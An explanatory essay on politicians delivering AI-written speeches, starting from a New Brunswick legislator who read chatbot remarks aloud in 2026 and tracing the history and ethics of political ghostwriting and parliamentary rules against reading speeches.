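# When politicians speak words written by AI: accountability, authenticity and disclosure

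## What happens when a politician speaks words written by AI?

Politicians have long delivered speeches written by other people. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some have delivered speeches written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that produces text in response to written instructions. In these speeches, a real politician chooses to say the words, whereas a deepfake is a faked recording in which a politician appears to say something they never said. People disagree about who is responsible for the AI-written words, whether they show what the speaker thinks, and whether the audience should know where they came from.

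Most of these speeches sound like any other speech, so listeners seldom learn how they were written. A legislator in New Brunswick, a province in eastern Canada, though, read out some of the chatbot's conversational remarks along with the speech.

On 9 June 2026, Bill Oliver, a member of the opposition Progressive Conservatives, was speaking about Bill 46, the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *Energy Sector Consumer Advocate Act* (2026). The governing Liberals had introduced the bill two weeks earlier. CJME, a Canadian radio station, reported that it would create an advocate to take up complaints from residents and small businesses and represent them before the board that sets power rates. Oliver warned that such offices lead citizens to expect more than the offices have the power to deliver. *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (Beschizza, 2026)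 transcribes what he said next: "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section". He also read out the rest of the sentence, which explained that the new version sounded like a speech to a legislature and less like a list of points, and then continued his speech.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1607* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, gives times from the official recording. The speech lasted just under 34 minutes, the first stray sentence came about 20 minutes in, and a similar one followed six minutes later. The entry lists only those two, but Gillham (2026), in *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern*, worked from a transcript of the whole speech and found a third, less than half a minute before the end. Oliver got as far as "This section adds roughly", broke off and said "excuse me". Gillham runs a company that sells AI-text detectors,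 software that estimates from wording whether an LLM produced a text, but anyone can check these lines against the recording. So Oliver did notice something, although Beschizza wrote that he never did. Beschizza also placed the speech in the middle of July, but the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick's *Journal of Assembly* (2026) dates the sitting, the 49th of the session, to Tuesday 9 June.

The recording shows no sign that any other member noticed, according to a news agency report in L'Écho de Laval (2026). About six weeks later, a clip appeared on a New Brunswick page of Reddit and drew thousands of comments. A *National Post* commentator, quoted in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kanadischer Politiker liest KI-Chatbot-Antwort vor* (2026), pointed out that Oliver was facing rows of rivals with every reason to ridicule him, and that none of them was listening closely enough to do it. Much of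 the anger online was about effort. One commenter quoted in Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026) complained that high schools hold their pupils to a stricter standard on AI.

Oliver responded on 29 July with a written statement saying that he had "employed AI to help prepare speaking notes", according to *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?*, a post on the legal humour blog Lowering the Bar, which took the wording from Canadian press coverage. He admitted that he had not proofread the text well enough. L'Écho de Laval reported that he also said AI should never replace people's own ability to express their thoughts and convictions, and that the substance of the speech had reflected his own feelings. Those last two claims are slightly at odds, and much of the debate about AI-written speeches is about how far meaning what a speech says can make up for letting AI write it.

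### How an LLM turns a prompt into a speech

The stray lines Oliver read out were pieces of an LLM's reply. Oliver's statement and CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026) both called them "AI prompts", but a prompt is the instruction a user gives to an LLM.

To produce a reply, the software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing, including political speeches, and then train it on instructions and good responses so that it answers a request instead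 of continuing it. Many current chatbots also search the web or generate a long stretch of working before they answer, but they still produce the final wording token by token. If a politician's prompt contains reasons for opposing a bill, those reasons shape the reply. If it contains only the name of the bill and the word "against", the model supplies the sort of reasons that speeches against such bills tend to contain. It has no other access to what the politician believes unless the politician or the software has provided earlier notes, speeches or conversations.

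The user can then ask for changes, and the model writes a new version using the whole conversation as input. Chatbots often introduce the new version with a sentence and follow it with a remark about what has changed. Both appear in the same message and typeface as the draft, and a user who copies the whole message copies them too.

Oliver's stray lines therefore give some evidence of how he, or someone working for him, made the speech. The first implies that there was an earlier version in short points. Lowering the Bar infers that Oliver supplied those points, but they could equally have come from an earlier chatbot reply. The second introduces a "more developed" version. "This section adds roughly" sounds like the start of a word count or running time, which chatbots tend to offer when asked to make something longer. None of this is proof, but it fits a speech that somebody built up section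 by section, partly for length. Length was one of the complaints about the speech. Megan Mitton, a Green member, said that it was boring and had kept the Assembly from more important work.

### How much of the work the AI does

"Used AI" covers a great deal, and a politician who admits to it has told the public very little. The main uses, from the lightest to the heaviest, run roughly like this:

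1. Correcting grammar. The politician writes the speech, and the LLM fixes spelling, agreement and the odd clumsy sentence. The claims and nearly all the words stay as they were.
2. Research. The LLM finds facts, comparisons or opposing arguments, and the politician composes the speech. Members of the New Brunswick Assembly have said openly that they do this. Gillham quotes Michelle Conroy, who in November 2024 credited AI with helping to look up which provinces cap rents, and David Coon, who a year later told the Assembly about asking AI whether AI would put an end to call centres.
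3. Drafting from the speaker's own notes. The politician decides what to argue and lists the points, and the LLM turns them into sentences and paragraphs.
4. Drafting from a one-line prompt. The politician supplies a topic and a side. The arguments, their order, the examples and the wording all come from the LLM.
5. Reading the output unedited. The politician delivers whatever came back, perhaps without having read it through.

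A speech is AI-assisted if a person wrote it with an LLM's help on research or grammar. It is AI-written if an LLM drafted it, whether from notes or a single line, because most of the wording comes from the LLM even if a person edits it afterwards. The distinction is blurry in practice, because enough editing turns an LLM's draft into the politician's own prose, and an LLM asked to "fix the grammar" can rewrite nearly every sentence.

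Lighter use of an LLM is not always safer. A politician who uses one only for research may speak few of its words but can still repeat its false claims. Coon told the Assembly in March 2026 that the province's own tourism chatbot had recommended a bus route that does not exist. A member who repeated an error like that in a speech they wrote themselves would mislead listeners more than one who read out an accurate LLM draft.

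The first four entries in the list describe what the politician contributes before the text exists, while reading the output unedited describes what the politician fails to do afterward. These are separate measures, because someone might write careful notes and never look at the result, or type one line and then check and rewrite every paragraph. Describing Oliver's case seems to require both. His statement about "speaking notes" suggests modest help with preparation, while the recording shows him reading a finished text word for word, including words that anyone who had read it beforehand would have removed.

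Written answers fit on the same scale. In January 2026 Rob Ashton, a candidate for the leadership of Canada's New Democratic Party, took questions on Reddit about climate change, employment and his French, among other things. Within a day a user had objected that AI had clearly written some of the replies. Ashton apologised and blamed an "overwhelming number of questions", as Unpublished's *NDP leadership candidate apologizes for using AI to respond to Reddit questions* (2026) recounts. The apology leaves open how much of Ashton's own thinking went into those replies, and for a voter who had asked one of the questions that matters more than the bare fact of AI use. (How often politicians do any of this is hard to measure, and a later section takes up the attempts.)

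### Animator, author and principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman's essay "Footing" (1979) argues that the ordinary word "speaker" combines three roles. The animator utters the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what they say. One person fills all three roles in everyday conversation, but Goffman observed that reading aloud from a script lets people voice words they had no part in forming and opinions they do not hold.

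A politician who writes and delivers a speech alone is animator, author and principal. With a speechwriter, the politician remains animator and principal, and the speechwriter takes over most of the author's role, though usually not all of it, since the politician may decide what to say and leave the speechwriter to find the words. If the speech promises a tax cut and no tax cut follows, voters blame the politician rather than the speechwriter, because only the politician was a principal.

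Oliver was plainly the animator on 9 June. The author's role is murkier. The stray lines indicate that an LLM composed at least some of the wording. If the short points were Oliver's, then he chose the sentiments and shares the role, much as he would have with a speechwriter. If the LLM produced the points as well, his contribution may have come to little more than a topic and a side. (Whether an LLM can "choose sentiments" in Goffman's full sense is doubtful. For present purposes it is enough that the wording came from it.)

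The remaining role is the principal. The LLM is a poor candidate, since it has no seat in the Assembly, no vote on Bill 46 and no electors to face, so either Oliver was the principal or the speech had none. One sentence he read out by mistake did have none. Oliver said "Here's a more natural, flowing version" aloud, in the chamber and on the record, but nobody took it as his position on anything. Saying words is evidently not enough to make someone their principal. Oliver must have some further connection to the argument about advocacy offices that he doesn't have to the note about flow.

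Politicians are usually thought to take responsibility for words someone else wrote by choosing to deliver them, which is called adoption. This is how a speechwriter's tax promise becomes the politician's promise. Adoption is harder to apply when the speaker does not know what the text says. On one view, Oliver adopted the whole speech on 9 June because he chose to deliver it, just as people can bind themselves to contracts they have not read, and he could later disown the stray lines as an obvious accident. On a stricter view, nobody can adopt an argument without having taken it in, so Oliver adopted his speech, if at all, seven weeks late, when he said that its substance reflected his own feelings. The first view makes it easy to hold politicians to their words, while the stricter view asks more of them but also gives them an excuse if they avoid reading their speeches beforehand.

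### Accountability and authenticity

Holding someone to their words is a matter of accountability. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the definition that much later work relies on in "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007). He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All three parts appear in Oliver's case, though untidily. He explained himself in the statement of 29 July, although Lowering the Bar noted that his sentence about the "prompts" avoided naming whoever had failed to remove them. Several forums judged him. Glen Savoie, his party's interim leader, called it a human mistake and said the party would work to make sure members' own voices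 are heard on the floor. Mitton said voters had elected members to "use our own brains and thoughts". The consequences so far have included ridicule across several countries, while the voters in Oliver's district can impose theirs only at an election. But none of this could begin for about six weeks, because the people entitled to an explanation did not know there was anything to explain. When the questions came, most concerned how Oliver had produced the speech, and far fewer people asked him to defend what it said about Bill 46.

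Authenticity is the fit between what politicians say and what they think or are, which is a separate question from who wrote the words. Politicians can believe a speech that someone else wrote and disbelieve one they wrote themselves. Oliver could therefore consistently concede authorship while claiming authenticity, as he did when he said that the substance reflected his own feelings. But authenticity is hard for listeners to judge. Knowing that a politician struggled over a paragraph gives them some reason, though a weak one, to think it shows the politician's mind. If they have just heard the politician read out a chatbot's remarks without noticing, they lose that reason and have only the politician's word to go on. Some critics would object even if the politician were sincere. Justin Ling, a *Toronto Star* columnist whom Beschizza quotes, wrote that people would still hate "chatbots doing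 our politicians' thinking for them" if the tools had none of their present faults. His complaint is about authorship, specifically the half of the author's role that consists of choosing what to say.

Oliver was the animator of his speech, and he has claimed to be its principal. His critics also wanted him to be its author, but few voters expect presidents or prime ministers with speechwriters to write their own speeches. Which of these roles must a politician fill to give voters what they are owed?

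## How did it become normal for politicians to speak other people's words?

For most of the history of ghostwriting, speakers employed writers and said nothing about it. Open acceptance came mostly in the twentieth century, most visibly in the United States, where speechwriters went from hidden helpers to minor celebrities in about sixty years. Even then, some uses of other people's words drew criticism, as Joe Biden's did in 1987. Britain and Canada had a separate custom, now nearly gone, that discouraged members of parliament from reading out prepared speeches, whoever had written them.

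### Speeches for hire in Athens

Litigants in classical Athens generally had to plead their own case before a large jury. Historians often say that the law required this, but *Amateur Litigants, Amateur Speakers* traces the evidence for such a law to a single remark that the Roman writer Quintilian made centuries later. Litigants could also give part of their time to a supporting speaker. Those who wanted more help and could pay for it hired a logographer, a professional who wrote speeches for others to deliver. The client described the dispute, the logographer wrote the speech, and the client memorised and recited it. In Goffman's terms, the client was both the animator, who spoke the words, and the principal, who stood to lose by the verdict, while the logographer did most of the author's work. Most clients were private citizens with a lawsuit, so Athens is a precedent for dividing the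 work between writer and speaker more than for political ghostwriting.

It is hard to say how much of a finished speech came from the logographer and how much from the client. Some clients probably bought a complete speech and coaching in how to deliver it, and others only a sketch and a few worked-out paragraphs. Dozens of speeches survive under the name of Lysias, one of the most admired logographers, who was active in the decades around 400 BC. *Lysias in Athens* describes the doubts of the classicist K. J. Dover, who thought that people had begun adding other writers' work to the collection while Lysias was still alive, and that scholars can say very little with full confidence about which speeches are his.

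Jurors knew that speechwriters existed. Comic poets joked about their greed, and Antiphon, an early logographer on trial for his part in an oligarchic coup, had to answer the accusation that he had profited from writing speeches for others. Yet in the speeches that survive, no speaker is candid about how he prepared. Whitehead (2003), in *Tradition and Originality*, discusses a standard opening in which litigants pleaded their inexperience at public speaking. Clients of Lysias used it too, so he was apparently paid to write their pleas of inexperience. Some logographers weren't proud of the work either. Isocrates wrote for the courts as a young man, later became famous for other things and, according to Whitehead, wished to forget the earlier work.

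Plato's *Phaedrus*, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1914), is a dialogue about speaking and writing that centres on Lysias. Phaedrus has just heard Lysias's latest speech and says he could never recite from memory what so clever a writer took so long to compose. He then reads it to Socrates from a scroll he had hidden under his cloak. Later he mentions that a politician has been attacking Lysias by repeatedly calling him a "speech-writer". Socrates finds this absurd. In the text on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he replies that statesmen love writing more than anyone, since whoever proposes a successful decree puts his own name at the top of it. He concludes that writing speeches is disgraceful only when it is done badly, and that doing it well requires the speaker to know the truth about the subject. A man who sincerely praised a donkey as a warhorse to someone who had never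 seen a horse would merely be ridiculous, but an orator equally ignorant about good and evil can persuade a city to do harm.

This defends people who write speeches, but leaves open whether anyone should deliver a speech that somebody else wrote. Bryan (2021), in *The Role of Lysias' Speech in Plato's Phaedrus*, argues that the question is still in the background, because Plato chose Lysias precisely as a man whose success depended on writing for others. Plato himself wrote words for Socrates to speak, and Bryan reads Lysias' rather weak speech as an example of how putting words in someone else's mouth can go wrong. Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates raises an objection that applies to ghostwriting. Written words, in the translation that Perseids reproduces, "always say only one and the same thing" when someone questions them, and a text under attack "always needs its father to help it".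 When a speaker delivers a ghostwritten text, its author is not there to defend it. Parliaments later discouraged reading speeches aloud for much the same reason.

### Washington's Farewell Address

George Washington published his Farewell Address as an open letter in a Philadelphia newspaper on 19 September 1796 and never delivered it as a speech. Three people had written it, but only Washington's name appeared on it.

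In 1792 Washington hoped to retire after one term as president, and he asked James Madison, then an ally in Congress, to draft an announcement from points he supplied. He ended up staying for a second term. In May 1796 he sent Alexander Hamilton, his former Treasury secretary, a text that quoted Madison's draft and added a long section of his own, and invited Hamilton to rewrite all of it if necessary. Washington wanted some trace of the old draft to survive because Madison had since joined the opposition, and the draft showed that Washington had been ready to leave office four years earlier.

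Hamilton wrote a new address and a corrected version of the old one. Washington preferred the new address, cut and revised it, and copied it out by hand for the printer. The two men argued over details by letter. When Washington regretted that the draft said nothing about a national university, Hamilton advised him to save that proposal for Congress and make only a brief remark on education. The published address includes that remark.

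The main warnings, about disunion, party spirit and foreign entanglements, were Washington's, though Hamilton developed them well beyond the notes he received. Most of the wording was Hamilton's, with a little of Madison's left in. By the stricter view of adoption, which requires a speaker to absorb an argument before answering for it, Washington did about as much as anyone could ask. He set the points, chose between two versions and edited the one he preferred line by line. Readers knew none of this, and Hamilton's friends thought they should not find out. After Hamilton died in 1804, his friends kept the drafts from his family to protect Washington's reputation, and his widow, Elizabeth Hamilton, had to go to court in the 1820s to get them back.

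### From literary clerk to White House department

Nineteenth-century presidents made relatively few speeches and sent their annual message to Congress in writing. Woodrow Wilson revived the practice of delivering it in person in 1913, radio arrived in the 1920s, and presidents began to have more speeches to give than they had time to write. In 1921 Warren Harding added the journalist Judson Welliver to the White House staff. Historians usually count Welliver as the first full-time presidential speechwriter, but his title, "literary clerk", gave the public little idea of his role. Harding had run a newspaper and wrote some of his speeches himself, so it is difficult to tell how much of the thinking or prose in any particular speech was Welliver's.

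Franklin Roosevelt wrote his speeches with a team that changed over his twelve years in office. Its best-known members were Samuel Rosenman, a New York judge, the playwright Robert Sherwood and Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide. Roosevelt told them what he wanted to argue and dictated passages, and they wrote drafts. A major speech might go through many versions, each with his changes. He himself dictated the short address asking Congress to declare war on Japan, but the first draft of his 1933 inaugural address came from Raymond Moley, a professor who advised him on policy. Moley later recalled that Roosevelt copied the draft out in longhand one night at his home in Hyde Park, and that Moley then threw the original into the fire and told Roosevelt the speech was now Roosevelt's own. Roosevelt kept the handwritten copy, with a note saying that he had written the address that evening.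 Another adviser, Louis Howe, seems to have later added the line about having nothing to fear except fear itself.

Moley meant that Roosevelt had adopted the speech as his own, but Roosevelt claimed much more than that in his note. Evidently a president in 1933 could use someone else's draft and still prefer posterity to think he had composed it. In 1937 a committee on the organisation of the presidency recommended that the president's new assistants should have "a passion for anonymity". Newspapers still reported on Rosenman and Sherwood during Roosevelt's presidency, and both men published books about working with him within seven years of his death.

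#### Sorensen and Kennedy

Ted Sorensen went to work for John F. Kennedy in 1953, when Kennedy was a new senator and Sorensen was 24. He stayed until Kennedy's death, advising on policy as well as writing, so it is hard to say which of them supplied the ideas. Kennedy called him "my intellectual blood bank", a phrase that Murray (2023), in *Once the 'intellectual blood banks' of the rich and powerful*, quotes to show that a good speechwriter does far more than imitate what the leader would have said. Murray runs an association of speechwriters and so has an interest in saying this. But Murray also complains of executives who never give their writers the time or frankness to learn how they think, and this point about access seems right, since Sorensen had eleven years of both.

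Kennedy wanted his 1961 inaugural address to be short and to emphasize foreign affairs, and he told Sorensen to study what made Lincoln's Gettysburg Address work. Sorensen collected suggestions from many people and drafted the speech. Kennedy dictated additions and revised it until the last day. Scholars still disagree about who first wrote several of the famous lines. Kennedy seems to have wanted credit for writing the speech, as Roosevelt had. A few days before the ceremony, he wrote passages by hand in front of a magazine reporter, although typed drafts already existed. The public knew Sorensen's name and roughly what he did, but he was discreet about who had written particular sentences. He liked to reply "Ask not" when people asked whether he had written the line telling Americans to ask what they could do for their country.

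*Profiles in Courage* caused Kennedy far more trouble than any of his speeches. He published it in 1956 as its sole author, thanking Sorensen in the preface as his research associate, and it won the Pulitzer Prize for biography the next year. In December 1957 the columnist Drew Pearson said on ABC that someone else had written it. Kennedy hired a lawyer and showed the network his notes, Sorensen swore in an affidavit that he was not the author, and ABC broadcast a retraction. Decades later the historian Herbert Parmet examined the manuscripts and concluded that Kennedy had directed the project while Sorensen, with help from academics, did most of the drafting. Sorensen said in his 2008 memoir that he had written a first draft of most chapters and that Kennedy had paid him generously for his work on the book. He still regarded Kennedy as the author because Kennedy had conceived the book, shaped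 it and taken responsibility for its contents.

That is closer to Goffman's definition of the principal, with a share of the author's role. The same two people worked in much the same way on the speeches, and nobody needed an affidavit about those. A Pulitzer Prize rewards writing, so anyone who accepts one claims to have done the writing. A senator who gave a speech in the late 1950s was evidently no longer making that claim, or was making it so weakly that showing it to be false would not have caused a scandal.

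#### Speechwriters become public figures

In 1969 Richard Nixon set up a writing and research office with its own head and a staff that included Ray Price, Pat Buchanan and William Safire, and later presidents kept some version of it. This made ghostwriting an official job, but it also separated many of the writers from policymaking. Sorensen had sat in on the decisions he later explained, while a member of a writing office was more likely to receive a decision someone else had made, turn it into a speech, and send the draft round the government for comment.

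Writers could still supply ideas in such a system, as they did for Ronald Reagan's 1987 speech at the Berlin Wall. Peter Robinson, a young speechwriter, has said that he developed the line demanding that the wall be torn down from a remark by his hostess at a dinner in West Berlin. Officials at the State Department and the National Security Council repeatedly tried to remove it, but Reagan decided to keep it. That decision was his only contribution to the line, though most people would call it the contribution that mattered.

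By then writers could take credit while their president was still alive. Safire became a *New York Times* columnist and Buchanan ran for president. Peggy Noonan, who drafted Reagan's address on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, published a bestselling memoir in 1990, a year after Reagan left office. Former White House writers formed a club named after Welliver. Newspapers profiled Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, while Obama was still a candidate. Claiming individual lines was still somewhat awkward. In 2002 the wife of David Frum, one of George W. Bush's writers, told friends by email that Frum had come up with the phrase "axis of evil", and the email reached the press. Frum left the White House soon afterwards, though he said that he had already resigned. By his own account, he had written "axis of hatred" and a colleague changed it.

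The public came to know that presidents had speechwriters, and anyone curious could find out who they were. But presidents did not open their addresses by naming the drafter, so this was not disclosure in the sense of telling an audience how a particular speech was written. The next section discusses the moral question of whether such background knowledge is enough to make ghostwriting honest.

### What Biden took from Kinnock

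In the same summer as Reagan's Berlin speech, Joe Biden was running for the Democratic presidential nomination. In May 1987 Neil Kinnock, leader of Britain's Labour Party, had asked in a speech why he was the first Kinnock in a thousand generations to get to university, and why his wife was the first in her family. He said their forebears, who could work underground for eight hours and then come up and play football, had talent but no platform to stand on. Biden admired the passage and used it on the campaign trail, several times with credit to Kinnock.

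At a debate in Iowa on 23 August, Biden left out the credit. He said he had started thinking on the way there about why he was the first in his family to go to university, and then asked the same about his wife, who was in the audience. He also spoke of ancestors who worked in the coal mines of Pennsylvania and came up after twelve hours to play football. The campaign of a rival, Michael Dukakis, gave reporters a video showing the two speeches side by side. Reporters then found unattributed lines from Robert Kennedy and Hubert Humphrey in other Biden speeches, and an episode of plagiarism at law school. Biden withdrew on 23 September.

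Biden's use of Kinnock's words caused a scandal in 1987 even though voters knew that candidates had speechwriters. There were two problems with it. Kinnock had not agreed to it, whereas a speechwriter agrees to hand over the words, usually for pay. The words were also autobiographical and partly untrue of Biden, who had no coal miners among his known ancestors and some of whose mother's relatives had been to college. Naming Kinnock would have solved the first problem. It would also have made the second less likely, because Biden would have been describing Kinnock's family rather than his own, but the false claims would have been just as false if Biden's own staff had invented them. Politicians could hire someone to write in the first person for them, provided that what they then said about themselves was true.

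Biden's aides, however, took the blame for the Robert Kennedy lines, which suggests that he may have delivered them without knowing where they came from. The press still treated the lines as further evidence against Biden, and he, not his aides, had to drop out of the race.

### The rule against reading speeches

By long-standing custom, members of the British parliament could use notes but were not supposed to read out a speech. The custom was meant to protect debate, but it also hindered ghostwriting. *Heading His Speech* (a scanning error for "Reading"), a 1908 item in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, describes how it was enforced against a Mr Sears, the member for Cheltenham. He was reading from a manuscript late at night, with almost nobody listening, when the chairman jumped up and called him to order.

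The fullest statement of the reasons against reading speeches comes from a House of Lords debate reported in Hansard (1936), the official record of parliamentary proceedings. The Earl of Crawford asked the House to deplore "the growing practice of reading speeches". He said that peers who arrived with a typescript ignored the previous speaker's argument, expected the next speaker to ignore them, and left when they had finished. He added that a written speech made it easier to evade difficult points, and he was "pretty sure" that people read because they had not mastered their subject.

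Several peers complained about authorship too. Ministers read out what their departments gave them, and one speaker recalled a suggestion that a gramophone on the table could do the job as well as the junior minister who spoke for the Foreign Office. Others read out briefs from outside bodies. Crawford named the Association of Municipal Corporations and the Gas Consumers' Union as examples, and objected that the result was often somebody else's prose. He added that a minister who had no time to prepare the subject would be quite unable to answer the debate afterwards, much as Socrates had complained that a written text cannot answer questions.

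Lord Snell, a Labour peer, gave the best defence of reading speeches. He said that some people with valuable knowledge are poor speakers, and that improvised speeches can last an hour and contain very little. He added that when a man has written a speech, listeners can reasonably assume he has thought about it. This defence only applies when speakers wrote their own speeches, so it doesn't support a minister reading a departmental text or a peer reading a lobby's brief, which were the cases that annoyed the House most.

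The Lords agreed to Crawford's motion, which he had described as an expression of their wish, not a binding rule. They accepted that ministers announcing policy, especially foreign policy, had to read their speeches, because a slip of the tongue could cause trouble abroad. By 1970, according to Hansard (1970), a sub-committee was also conceding that many peers might want "extended notes", as long as they did not stick to them too closely. The UK Parliament guide to Lords procedure still mentions a "rule against reading speeches" in a paragraph about electronic devices.

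#### The Canadian version and Speaker Beaudoin's statement

Canada inherited the custom from Britain and had trouble with it early. *Rules of Order and Decorum*, a chapter of the Canadian House of Commons' parliamentary manual, quotes an 1886 resolution in which members complained about long speeches that resembled "carefully and elaborately prepared written essays". They said these speeches wasted time, lengthened sessions, raised the cost of printing the debates and put the public off following them. The resolution did not stop the practice, and successive Speakers, who preside over the House, had to keep discouraging it.

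In 1956 Speaker René Beaudoin set out the position in what people often call a ruling. The manual calls it a statement, which he had printed in the House's journals with the members' consent, and its third edition still treats his summary as definitive. Any member could refer to notes. Beyond that, he listed those who could read a speech or use full notes:

- the prime minister, cabinet ministers, party leaders and members speaking on their behalf, for important policy speeches;
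- new members making their first speech;
- members speaking in a language other than their mother tongue, which matters in a bilingual parliament;
- members in technical debates, in the debate on the budget, and in the one that follows the Speech from the Throne, where the government presents its programme.

Beaudoin exempted ministers and party leaders, the members most likely to have someone writing for them, from the custom against reading speeches. When they spoke on policy they committed a government or a party, so exact wording mattered more than spontaneity. Ordinary members, whose job in a debate was to answer other members, had to speak without a script. In Goffman's terms, those who spoke as principals for an institution could leave the writing to others, while everyone else was expected to compose at least some of what they said as they spoke.

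#### How the custom lapsed

The custom against reading speeches depended on the chair enforcing it and members minding when someone broke it, so it could fade without any parliament repealing a rule. According to the Canadian manual, members turned to prepared texts as demands on their time grew, and the chair became "disinclined to insist". When somebody objected, the usual answer was that members may refer to notes, which avoided the question of whether the member had been reading. In April 2003 the Speaker told members that reading a speech was prohibited but that the chair did not enforce the prohibition, adding, "It is terrible, but what can one do?" His remarks are on openparliament.ca, a site that republishes Canadian debates. He also said that the ban was in the Standing Orders, the House's written rules, but according to the manual no standing order formally forbids reading. In the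 same year the House made portable lecterns available to any member who asked for one.

A few members tried to revive the custom. In June 2011 Michael Chong, a Conservative, raised a point of order and cited two editions of the manual in favour of notes and "the real cut and thrust of debate" (openparliament.ca). In June 2025 another Conservative, Garnett Genuis, mentioned in passing that members once could not read anything in the House (openparliament.ca, 2025).

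The same change happened in Britain at about the same time. In February 1982 Eric Deakins, a Labour backbencher, complained that four members had openly read their speeches from beginning to end in a single debate on overseas aid. According to Hansard (1982), he had noticed that other members chatted through those speeches and never tried to interrupt, while speakers working from notes got plenty of interventions. The Speaker congratulated him on not having read out his complaint, then said that the House had always allowed "copious use of notes". He suggested that members sometimes read because they were anxious to use their limited time well. That December the Speaker still told the Commons that "we do not read our speeches or our questions", in another exchange in Hansard (1982), though a member had just accused several others of doing so.

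Time limits probably led more members to read from scripts. The Commons first experimented with limits in the 1980s, and by the Brexit debates Speakers were sometimes allowing backbenchers three minutes or less. In *Is the House of Commons losing the art of debate?*, Grew blames these limits, together with rules that gave members no extra time for taking interruptions, for members reading out even their questions. A script is more useful than notes to a member who has two minutes and no reason to give way. Members used to shout "Reading!" at anyone who relied on a script. In November 2025 Sir Desmond Swayne asked whether the House might return to that practice, and the deputy speaker referred members to the guide on courtesies (Hansard, *Point of Order*, 2025).

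Once the custom against reading speeches ended, backbenchers could read words from almost anywhere. In *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* ("digital asbestos" means AI), Smith (2026) writes that Canadian members depend on talking points from their leaders' offices, and that government backbenchers can get speeches on some bills from civil servants, which he calls scandalous. He proposes banning prepared speeches, returning to the 1956 list of exceptions, and ending the twenty-minute slots that members feel obliged to fill. He wanted this long before members began reading AI-written speeches, and the arguments made in 1886 and 1936 would support his case almost unchanged. Such a ban would make it much harder to deliver a text the speaker had never looked at. It would do less to stop members from using other people's words, since they could still memorize a speech, as many Athenian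 litigants did with speeches written by logographers.

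## Is it deceptive to speak words a human ghostwriter wrote?

Ernest Bormann, who taught speech at the University of Minnesota, thought politicians who used speechwriters were deceiving people, even though the public knew such writers existed. Defenders of the profession still argue against his article "Ethics of Ghostwritten Speeches" (1961). Knapp and Hulbert quote its central passage at length in *Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (2017). Knapp ran a communications firm for more than a decade and often wrote speeches for executives and officials, so the book is not hostile to the trade.

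Bormann argues that voters get to know a candidate largely through what the candidate says and writes, so a candidate who reads out a speech full of quiet humour, worldliness and sharp intelligence should "be that kind of man". Bormann imagined a speech with three collaborators, one funny, one worldly and one clever. If the speaker has none of these qualities, the audience is admiring somebody who does not exist, and the speech "is a deceit". Ghostwriters describe something similar. Boston University's *The hidden process behind many genuine celebrities* reports that Michel Anteby and Nicholas Occhiuto interviewed more than 70 of them and concluded that the work involves a ghostwriter, a client and a third figure, the client's "crafted self".

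So for Bormann, ghostwriting becomes deceptive when the speech gives a false picture of the speaker. By that standard, a writer who gives a humourless candidate a joke misleads voters, though the same joke would only help a witty candidate. This is hard to judge, because listeners cannot know how funny the candidate would have been unaided, and the candidate may not know either. Knapp and Hulbert point out that applause for a ghostwritten speech can persuade speakers that they are as expert as the speech made them seem.

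Bormann also accused people of inconsistency because they punish university students for handing in papers that somebody else wrote, yet accept speeches that presidents and governors obtained in the same way. Apparently, he concluded, such speeches are "not to be taken as representative of honest, independent ability and achievement". Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, surveyed 20 speechwriters, most of whom worked for governments, and most rejected this conclusion. One called it "ridiculous" and another "stupid". But Bormann said "apparently" because he was stating what people who accept ghostwritten speeches would have to believe about them. Anyone who rejects the conclusion needs to explain why a speech differs from a term paper.

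Part of the explanation is that universities set papers to find out what students can do, and tell students so. The US Office of Research Integrity, which deals with misconduct in science, treats ghost authorship as generally unethical but mentions speechwriters as a possible exception. Scholars were slow to test the reasons given for such an exception. *The ghosts unmasked* (Einhorn, 1982) reviewed the literature on speechwriting and called the research "shallow, scanty, and disorganized".

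Four defences of ghostwriting are common, and one example can test them all. Suppose a health minister tells a conference of nurses about the night his father lay on a trolley in a hospital corridor while a nurse went looking for a blanket. The story comes from the life of his speechwriter, who thought the draft needed something human. Nothing like it ever happened to the minister or his father, but the minister liked the story and kept it in.

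The speech could pass Bormann's test even though the event it describes is false. If the minister really is a warm man who feels grateful to nurses, the speech gives a fair picture of his character. Bormann also wanted candidates to be honest and to present themselves as they are, which rules the story out. But that is the ordinary rule against lying, and it would apply equally if the minister had made the story up himself.

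### "Everybody knows they have speechwriters"

The convention defence is the most common reply to Bormann, and it runs as follows:

1. Listeners know that people in high office use speechwriters.
2. Because they know this, they do not treat a speech as a sample of the speaker's own writing.
3. A speech deceives people only if it gives them a false belief.
4. So an ordinary ghostwritten speech deceives nobody.

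Riley and Brown (1996), in *Crafting a public image*, tested how far this is true. They surveyed university business students to compare three positions from the literature: that ghostwriting deceives audiences, that it is a normal service to an organisation, and the speechwriters' own view that they only help speakers say what they mean. According to Knapp and Hulbert, most students expected people "of 'position'" to use speechwriters, and guessed on average that 84 percent of them did. This is good support for the first step, at least among business students, who may know more about corporate communications than most voters do.

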